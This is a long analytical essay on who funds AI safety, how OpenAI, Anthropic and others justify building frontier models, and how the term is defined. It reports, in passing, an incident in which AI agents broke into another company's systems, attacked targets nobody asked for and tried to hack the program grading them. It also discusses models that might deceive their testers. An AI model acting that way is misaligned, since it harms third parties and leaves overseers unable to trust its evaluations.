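The records support much of the first half. Musk and Open Philanthropy were the only two sources of money for the 2015 awards, and Moskovitz and Tallinn appear among both the charitable donors and the commercial investors. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $709,567 to extend MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and one of $2,587,634 to buy computing power for a laboratory at Berkeley. Gebru's figure for Anthropic, $704 million, equals the sum of the two rounds, although she dated both to 2021. She also said that most of it came from effective altruist billionaires. Anthropic's announcements do not give each investor's share, but her claim is plausible given who led the rounds.

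Her argument is weaker where she treats the donors as one movement. She includes Musk and Thiel partly because each spoke at an effective altruism conference, but speakers at a conference may not share its views. Musk had, however, called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, a "close match for my philosophy".

It is much harder to show that the money changed research priorities. Three hundred applications arrived in a few weeks, perhaps because the grants drew researchers into a subject they would otherwise have ignored, or perhaps because many already wanted to work on it and lacked the means. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the 2015 winners would have found money elsewhere. It said openly that it was trying to build a field and attract talented people to it, which is close to what Gebru accused donors of doing, but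 that intention doesn't prove that the grants had this effect.

The last step in Gebru's argument, that safety money led to more frontier systems, is partly documented. Open Philanthropy gave unrestricted money to a laboratory that was mainly advancing the state of the art, and Anthropic's investors paid for large models. Whether the world got more such systems because of this money depends on what would have happened without it. Gebru says OpenAI's founders had committed $1 billion in 2015, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was equal to 3% of what they had promised. Anthropic might have struggled without its early backers, since few other people were buying shares in a company of 40 staff with this aim, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invested later. Safety-minded donors plausibly made the race start sooner, but it is hard to believe there would have been no race without them.

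Commercial rivalry better explains one of her examples. OpenAI at first stopped users of its image generator from sharing realistic faces, then dropped the rule after Stability AI, a new competitor, called such measures "paternalistic". A company worried about market share could have made the same choice without any effective altruist donors.

### Replies to Gebru

Defenders of the field answer that the concern is older than the companies. MIRI was founded in 2000, a decade before DeepMind and 15 years before OpenAI. This refutes the idea that laboratories invented the danger to advertise their products. Gebru made a different claim, that the belief came first and the money and the companies followed, and DeepMind's early history fits her account rather well. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's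 founders to Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. They also note that MIRI began with the aim of speeding up AGI and turned to the risks in 2005.

A better reply to Gebru is that many of the people these donors paid want the companies to stop, so her conclusion cannot hold for everyone funded under the label. MIRI took Open Philanthropy's money and the Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's, yet Yudkowsky of MIRI and the institute have both called for a pause or stronger measures. The institute says on its *Finances* web page that it refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI.

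The separation is incomplete, though, because Tallinn was already on the institute's board when he led Anthropic's first funding round, and he is still there. The institute says he is one of five directors, all subject to the same policy on conflicts of interest. A donor can reasonably support both a cautious company and its opponents in the hope that one of them is right, but Gebru's readers can also reasonably wonder which of the two had more effect. Anthropic received far more money, with its first round alone more than thirty times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI.

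Some effective altruists dismissed the article as a bad-faith attack. One reader, commenting under a copy on an effective altruism website, thought Gebru was wrong to believe that investors had captured safety research to make money. But the reader said the best way to disprove this was to work on the harms she described, such as the exploitation of workers who produce training data. The reader somewhat misread Gebru, who blamed an ideology at least as much as a wish for profit. Still, work on those harms would give critics something they could check.

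### After FTX

Bankman-Fried's fraud, for which he was sentenced to 25 years in prison, removed one of the largest funders of this work and embarrassed the others. When Gebru's article appeared, the Future Fund's staff had already resigned, but the NeurIPS workshop was still advertising the fund as its sponsor. Pollard reports that the scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation, and quotes the head of an animal welfare group as saying that the movement has learned not to depend on any one donor.

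The FTX fraud seems to have damaged the phrase "AI safety" much less than it damaged the movement. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Wired published Gebru's article, and the sharp rise in news coverage that Nerlich found came soon afterwards. Within a year the British government had used the phrase in the name of a state institute. News counts cannot separate the effect of FTX on the term from the effect of ChatGPT, or show whether the people using the phrase thought well of it. But Gebru's article gave sceptics a lasting link between the term and FTX, because readers who first saw "AI safety" there saw it alongside a cryptocurrency fraud.

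Four years later, Shultz (2026) made the same objection to a larger target. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* complains that Anthropic's share offering has enriched people who are effective altruists, sympathise with the movement or are "hiding in plain sight". If Shultz is right about the last group, the old label, "effective altruism", still has a drawback that "AI safety" does not.

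### Where the money comes from in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving remains the best-known philanthropic funder. Pollard puts its total funding since 2014 at more than $8 billion, while a year earlier Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $4 billion. Both figures include global health and animal welfare, so the amount that went to AI safety is unclear from them. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. It is funded largely by a 2021 gift from Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, which the page *Vitalik Buterin* on Kris Yotam's wiki values at $665 million.

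Governments fund AI safety work through bodies such as the British institute. Ministers decide what this money is for, as they did when they set bias aside in 2025, and they are not bound by any donor's definition of the term.

Companies seldom publish what they spend on their own safety teams, and the figure would be hard to calculate anyway. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is also improving a product, so accountants could reasonably classify that salary in different ways. When companies do announce a figure, it may be for related work rather than safety itself. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services defend against cyberattacks with AI tools, training and technical help, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The newspaper linked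 the commitment to worries about safety because one of OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. Narrower definitions of AI safety would class protecting a power company from hackers as AI security instead.

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, but it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Over about eight months in 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), drawing on The New York Times.

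Much of this has nothing to do with AI safety in any of its usual meanings. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local organisations, including arts groups and newsrooms, to explore how AI might help them. Of the three programmes on the foundation's website, "AI Resilience" is the closest to safety. It supports technical ways of "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". Another programme aims to cure diseases.

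Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 could provide far more funding than all earlier sources. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, or about 16,000 times the awards of 2015. The company plans to put a further 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own. Pollard cautions that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, that the shares may lose value, and that nobody knows which causes the new donors will choose. Charities working on extreme poverty and wild animals are also preparing for the money, and one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children.

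If even a small part of this money reaches AI safety, the source of the field's funding will have changed. In 2015 donors who had made fortunes from Facebook, Skype and electric cars gave to a subject with almost no money of its own. The new fortunes come from selling frontier models. A researcher who depends on a gift of Anthropic shares has some reason to hope the company does well, whatever the donor intended, so Gebru's concern about independence applies more strongly now than when she published it. The Future of Life Institute's refusal also costs it more, though its stated policy covers companies and does not mention gifts from their employees.

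### Whether the money changed the meaning

Payments show who knew whom and who had the chance to influence whom. They do not show that funding changed how anyone used "AI safety", because donors tend to choose people who already agree with them. When Open Philanthropy explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also recalled that OpenAI had at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had publicly moved towards Open Philanthropy's view. If it had moved a year later, the change would have looked like a result of the grant and the new director's influence.

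Shared culture is a rival explanation to funding. Campos and Schiff trace the field's outlook to a culture that grew up around MIRI, with its own blog and core texts and a preference for calculation in ethics. They think this culture's prominence in Silicon Valley helps to explain its influence on the companies, and they cite the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". People who read the same essays and live in the same city could arrive at the same definition without any grants.

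A fairer test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The 2015 competition was well suited to this because it had nearly 300 applicants, and Open Philanthropy studied the proposals whose funding depended on its extra million. If the narrow winners went on to define AI safety differently from the narrow losers, the money would be the most likely reason. But the rejected proposals are confidential, and nobody seems to have tracked what the applicants did afterwards.

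Even that comparison could miss the main effect. Grants could narrow the meaning of "AI safety" without changing any researcher's mind, by affecting who stays in the field. Suppose a person who studies extinction gets funding, hires students and stays, while a person who wants to audit hiring systems under the same heading is turned down and goes to work in AI ethics or at a bank. After ten years of such decisions, the typical member of the field would mean something narrower by the term than the typical applicant once did.

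## Company statements: building frontier AI described as safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money from people who worried about AI safety, and both spent much of it on more powerful models. In their own documents, the companies defend this as consistent with safety. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, so it matters who builds it. They add that researchers need the strongest models to learn how to make such models safe, and that a leading company can influence its rivals and the law. If they are right, a careful company reduces the danger by building frontier models, and "AI safety" can describe all of its work as well as the work of the team that looks for faults. Critics have disputed every step of this argument, and in 2026 several people who had worked at the companies joined them.

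### OpenAI's Charter and its later principles

The belief that nobody can stop AI is older than OpenAI. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, reproduces the message.

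Three years later OpenAI turned this reasoning into a public Charter. Its mission was to make sure that everyone gains from AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter contains no evidence for that claim, which is perhaps unsurprising in a one-page list of principles. But without the claim, the same mission might have been a reason to set up a research institute or a lobbying group instead.

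OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It was concerned that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Much therefore depends on who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, since OpenAI never has to stop competing if it finds no rival that qualifies.

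The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but in April 2026 the company published a newer document called "Our Principles". Euronews (2026) compared the two and found that AGI, once central, had become one part of a wider business. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more personal, more political and more focused on present-day problems. According to a comparison reposted by Index.vn, the new text also omits the promise to step aside. OpenAI instead stresses "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that people can find the problems and adapt. The company believes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old promise still holds.

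### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

The fullest version of the argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which the company still keeps online. Anthropic wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that larger models were predictably more capable. It guessed that computing power might grow another thousandfold over five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level systems within a decade at more than 10%. It said it might have preferred the change to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected.

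That forecast has held up well, but it gives weaker support to the idea that powerful AI was coming anyway, because several of Anthropic's founders were partly predicting the results of their own work. They had worked out the "scaling laws" behind the forecast, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how a method's success changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic added that renting access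 to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to retrain a model or study its internal workings have to develop it themselves.

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" acknowledges that the company faces a "difficult trade-off" if safety research requires large models. Research done for safety might bring dangerous technology into use sooner, but too much caution might leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

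Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are already mostly sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, toxic output and economic upheaval. In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected to be most useful in this scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this, "sound the alarm" and help stop anyone from building such systems. The company said it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence otherwise.

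The people carrying out this plan would have to recognise evidence that their company's main activity should end. Anthropic warned that this evidence might look like success, because a model that passed very hard tests could be either well aligned or deceiving its testers. The company hoped to tell these cases apart through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts. It called this research a "big, risky bet".

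Anthropic also had to decide which of its work counted as safety. It put research that makes models better at everything in one category, research that makes them more helpful, honest and harmless in a second, and research that checks whether training for those qualities has worked in a third. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was hard to classify. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. It made chatbots much more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Anthropic reported that people in the field often debate whether it "really" was safety research. The company believed it was, partly because later safety methods build on it. By that reasoning, much ordinary product development would also count as safety research if a later safety method depended on it.

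Anthropic has changed its attitude to being first. In a 2023 essay, it said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun releasing it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. The essay's argument required only that a company be near the frontier, not ahead of everyone else. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the strategy "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader can pull others along with more force. He acknowledges a "real tension", since a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field.

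Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI. He also argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and he objects to treating that probability as fixed, like the odds in a throw of dice.

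### Other companies' definitions

Google DeepMind has given one of the more exact definitions. In a 2025 paper on AGI safety and security, its researchers divided the risks into misuse by a person, misalignment (the system knowingly does what its developers did not intend), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm arises from many parties' actions, with no single one at fault). They concentrated on misuse and misalignment and expected ordinary engineering practice to deal with many mistakes. An unintentionally biased hiring model would probably count as a mistake, which is a risk outside the paper's main concern.

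In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. He said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the industry's term for policing what users post and see. The company proposed to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. The nuclear comparison conveys how serious Sutskever thinks a failure would be, but little about how the company would make its system safe. Nuclear engineers argue for the safety of a particular plant with known hazards, and the company's founding announcement described no equivalent.

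When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he tied AI safety to the system's character. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around, because people make the world more interesting. If he is right, safety comes from the system's own interests and needs fewer restrictions. But this was a conjecture about motives, and curiosity seems a poor guarantee of kindness, since biologists dissect mice even though they find them fascinating.

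The companies agree that they should build frontier AI, but on little else about safety. OpenAI's Charter and Sutskever's announcement focus on a single future system, while DeepMind's paper focuses on categories of severe harm. Anthropic's essay also covers toxicity and bias, partly as early examples of worse problems to come.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

American charities describe their mission each year on a public tax form. OpenAI's forms for 2022 and 2023 give its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which became public in November 2025, omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

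Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and concluded that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. He pointed out that the change coincided with the company's conversion into a more conventional business. Willison (2026) compared the filings in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and showed that OpenAI had cut nearly the whole statement, including the words about financial return.

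In the texts that Gioino (2026) reprints in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, only the 2022 and 2023 filings contain the word "safely", although she writes that every filing before the latest one did. The filings before 2022 used the phrase "safe AI technology", so the latest filing is the only one that does not mention safety in some form.

The new sentence on the tax form is almost word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which long predates the restructuring, so OpenAI did not invent it for its investors. But the form omits the pledge to build safe AGI that immediately follows the mission in the Charter. In its restructuring announcement, which Gioino quotes, OpenAI gave an explanation in line with the Charter. It said it would pursue its mission mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", and that the words had changed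 "to serve the same goal". On this account, safety is one of the means of achieving benefit. Some people who fear extinction would accept that order, having long complained that "safety" sets too low a standard. But the account does not explain why OpenAI had to remove safety from the form.

The mission's wording also has practical consequences. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the board of the new for-profit company must consider only the mission, not financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the non-profit's board can also halt a release on safety grounds. Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold either board to account for safety when the mission does not mention it. A director could answer that the mission still rules out a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would benefit nobody. That argument is more convincing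 for extinction than for a chatbot that harms a few users while helping many. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so there would be few people to raise this objection.

"Safety" may not mean the same thing to Ebrahim as it does in the Charter. He mentions lawsuits in which families allege that OpenAI's products contributed to suicides, which concern consumer safety, while the Charter's section on safety is about AGI. One adverb on a tax form is not enough to show which kind of safety OpenAI had promised and then stopped promising.

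### Whether safety-minded builders speed up the race

Companies that act on this argument may speed up the race they worry about, and their history gives some support to that charge. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk and Sutskever, who had both helped found OpenAI, started their own companies. Each could say that the world needed a more responsible builder, and together they added four companies to the race. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can make the same argument, and the leaders have given people reasons for distrust.

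This does not prove that any one of them was wrong to enter. Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Checking this would require knowing how much safer other companies became because of Anthropic's example, and how much earlier dangerous systems will arrive because of its competition. Nobody has measured either. The hiring story is evidence that competitors pay attention to Anthropic's practices, but it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it.

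Matuschak's notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay call it unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and that anyone who expected them to resist should explain why at length. He also asked why other laboratories would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's hiring story partly answers that question. On incentives, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders would need to see the company's accounts and internal plans to judge how often, and how much.

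Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He resigned in September 2026, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate under competitive pressure. By his account, researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

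Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were "not clearly on track to" do so. He was giving his personal views, but few people are better placed to judge which of the three scenarios the company is in, and his answer fits the pessimistic one about as well as the intermediate one. It is debatable whether his reply counts as the alarm that Anthropic promised to sound in its 2023 essay, or whether that alarm would have to come from the company and include a decision to stop.

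Joe Benton, another departing employee, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If so, it matters less than Amodei supposes whether the company building AI has good intentions. Benton was leaving to join METR, an independent organisation that tests the companies' models, so he did not regard the companies as beyond influence.

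### Whether anyone can test a system with no defined use

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the goal of building AGI. They say it was inspired by seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. In a 2024 paper, they trace these movements' values to the eugenics movement of the last century and argue that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

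Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on that history. They apply the safety engineer's rule that nothing is safe except in a stated use. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application. Someone testing our hiring model, for example, can list the jobs, the kinds of applicant and the ways a ranking might be unfair, then decide what error rate is acceptable. There is no such list for AGI. OpenAI's definition, for instance, sets a level of performance across most paid work but doesn't mention a setting or a user. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible.

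The companies' documents suggest some replies. Under iterative deployment, developers learn what a general system is for by watching people use it, and they correct faults as they appear. Interpretability would let developers inspect the system itself, much as a programmer reviews code, without having to foresee every use. Testers can also look for one dangerous ability at a time, as in the study in which novices try to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, without listing everything the chatbot might do.

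These replies show that researchers can learn something about the safety of a general system, but not that anyone could declare it safe. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that even very hard tests might not separate the best case from the worst. Gebru and Torres appear to be right on that point, at least until interpretability is much better. Their remedy is less helpful for existing general-purpose models, which people will keep using for tasks that nobody defined in advance.

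David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, criticised iterative deployment as trial and error in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had written the safety reports for a dozen launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. An agent that attacks a power grid may be impossible to correct afterwards, unlike a chatbot that insults someone.

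Robinson wanted standards closer to those of a nuclear plant, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not answer his objection, which was to the method of strengthening practices after something has gone wrong.

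### Amodei's plan to slow down

About four days after Coxon resigned, the head of his former company, Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this work might move faster than anyone could understand the results. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

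His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training altogether. He considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose the benefits of AI.

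Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he said, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

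This weakens one part of the original argument, Anthropic's 2023 claim that it had to build larger models because researchers could not learn enough from existing ones. If today's models give researchers enough to study for a year or two, as Amodei believes, then safety research no longer justifies building the next ones immediately. He has to rely on his other reasons, mainly the benefits of AI and the danger from less careful builders. His outside evaluators weaken the argument a little further, because if METR's staff can study a frontier model inside another company, safety researchers need access to such models but do not have to own them.

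In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a general power to pace development. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, and the government might be able to block training or a release. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Other companies were friendlier, and OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

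David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. However, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he had told the companies to go ahead and slow down, without asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline them through product liability, which would make them pay for the harm they cause, and he opposed any system in which the government approves models. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

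The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. A limit on the pace of AI development that applies to every company keeps them in their present order, and Anthropic is at or near the front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Audits and embedded evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But the rules are aimed at frontier developers, and they would let a government block Anthropic's training runs as well as its competitors', a power that companies seeking protection from competition do not usually ask for.

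Liability is a reasonable remedy when safety means protecting consumers, because a customer injured by a product can sue. It works poorly for the harms Amodei describes, since a company might be unable to pay for damage to the whole internet, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Sacks and Amodei therefore disagree about policy partly because they want to prevent different harms, although Sacks also thinks the larger fears are overblown.

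Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the other direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and for that reason he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and reportedly telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He wants people to take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they would put the limits into law, although Amodei would still write the first draft.

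### Bengio's call to leave

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He said they reply that they are locked in a race. Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had trained on his work, under a headline telling anyone who prioritises safety to leave frontier AI companies.

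One worry about Bengio's appeal is that the least careful people would remain at the companies. The appeal also conflicts with Amodei's Race to the Top, which works because some talented people care about safety and will go to whichever company takes it most seriously, so the companies have a reason to compete for them. If those people refused to work for any frontier company, each company would lose that reason, unless it expected to win them back by changing much more than it has so far. Bengio is in effect proposing a strike, which would achieve much less if only a few people joined, and nobody knows how many would. Benton's move to METR suggests a middle course, in which people leave the companies and return as inspectors, but this depends on the companies letting them in.

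### Evidence of intent

A company's public statements can show what position it took on a certain date and whether it kept to that position. For instance, they can show that Anthropic was content in 2023 to stay slightly behind and later saw advantages in leading. Such statements are weak evidence of motives, because a cynical company might have published the same essay as a sincere one.

Private messages are better evidence of motive than public statements, and Altman's email to Musk is one of the few available. Before OpenAI existed, Altman already believed that AI was unstoppable and wanted the technology to belong to the world, so the company's marketing department did not invent its public argument. He also wanted to beat Google, so the email does not fit the simplest account given by either OpenAI's defenders or its critics.

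Hubinger's statement that his employer has no plan looks like an admission that damages the speaker, and such admissions usually deserve extra trust. But admitting danger may do little harm and some good to a company with a reputation for candour about danger. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges existential risks. Companies can be sued for omitting a serious risk from a prospectus, so lawyers tend to include whatever might matter, and the passage may reflect their caution more than the founders' beliefs.

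Promises that outsiders can check are more useful. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who will be able to report whether they have the same access as employees. Amodei has also written that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise is much harder to check, because only the company can say what it believes.

Knowing exactly why people made an argument would not show that it was right. Bengio writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning and now thinks he was wrong, though he was not lying to anyone.

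## Arguments over how the term should be defined

Philosophers and safety engineers have tried to settle by argument how people ought to use the term "AI safety". Company statements and old documents show only how people have used it.

### The case for the broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat defining AI safety as a choice that can be made well or badly. They recommend a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compare it with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception defines AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic risk from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines it as a branch of safety engineering, distinguished by methods such as hazard analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the Engineering Conception is a rival only if it defines the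 field by its methods, because defining the field by its aim of reducing harm would restate the Safety Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which guides how they use the word in practice. For example, the members of a chess club may believe they admit anyone who loves the game but actually admit only people who win. They use the distinction to explain how researchers can endorse the Safety Conception and still treat work on bias as marginal.

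Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then said it was particularly concerned with existential risk. They also cite researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI who defined safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such quotations show that careful people slip into the narrow usage, but not how often. At least one text that Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as broad, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was only about accidents. Some researchers' stated definitions may therefore be narrower than "any harm" to begin with.

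Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three conceptions by asking what a definition of the field is for, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition that explains why the central research programmes belong together and whose adoption would help reduce the harm AI does.

One purpose of a definition is to explain what work in the field has in common. Some AI safety researchers write philosophical arguments about whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and others write software that detects unusual inputs. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI, but it is hard to name much else they share. The Catastrophic Conception does not easily explain why the software counts as AI safety, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that work in much the same way whether the harm is minor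 or catastrophic. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. The philosophical arguments are hard to fit under the Engineering Conception, since hazard analysis cannot show whether intelligent agents in general tend to seek power. That conception would also exclude proposals to license large training runs.

To compare the definitions for practical purposes, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one definition. The first ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent and consults whoever knows most about preventing it. The other two do the same, except that one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these restrictions to cause problems. Experts on present harms would be absent when politicians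 discussed AI safety, even though some catastrophes, such as the collapse of democratic institutions, look like larger versions of what these experts already study. Two teams could run the same experiment on the same model, and only the team that added a paragraph about future systems would count as doing AI safety. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

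The recommendations are that research on bias and research on catastrophe should appear at the same conferences, that companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety should accept applicants who never mention extinction.

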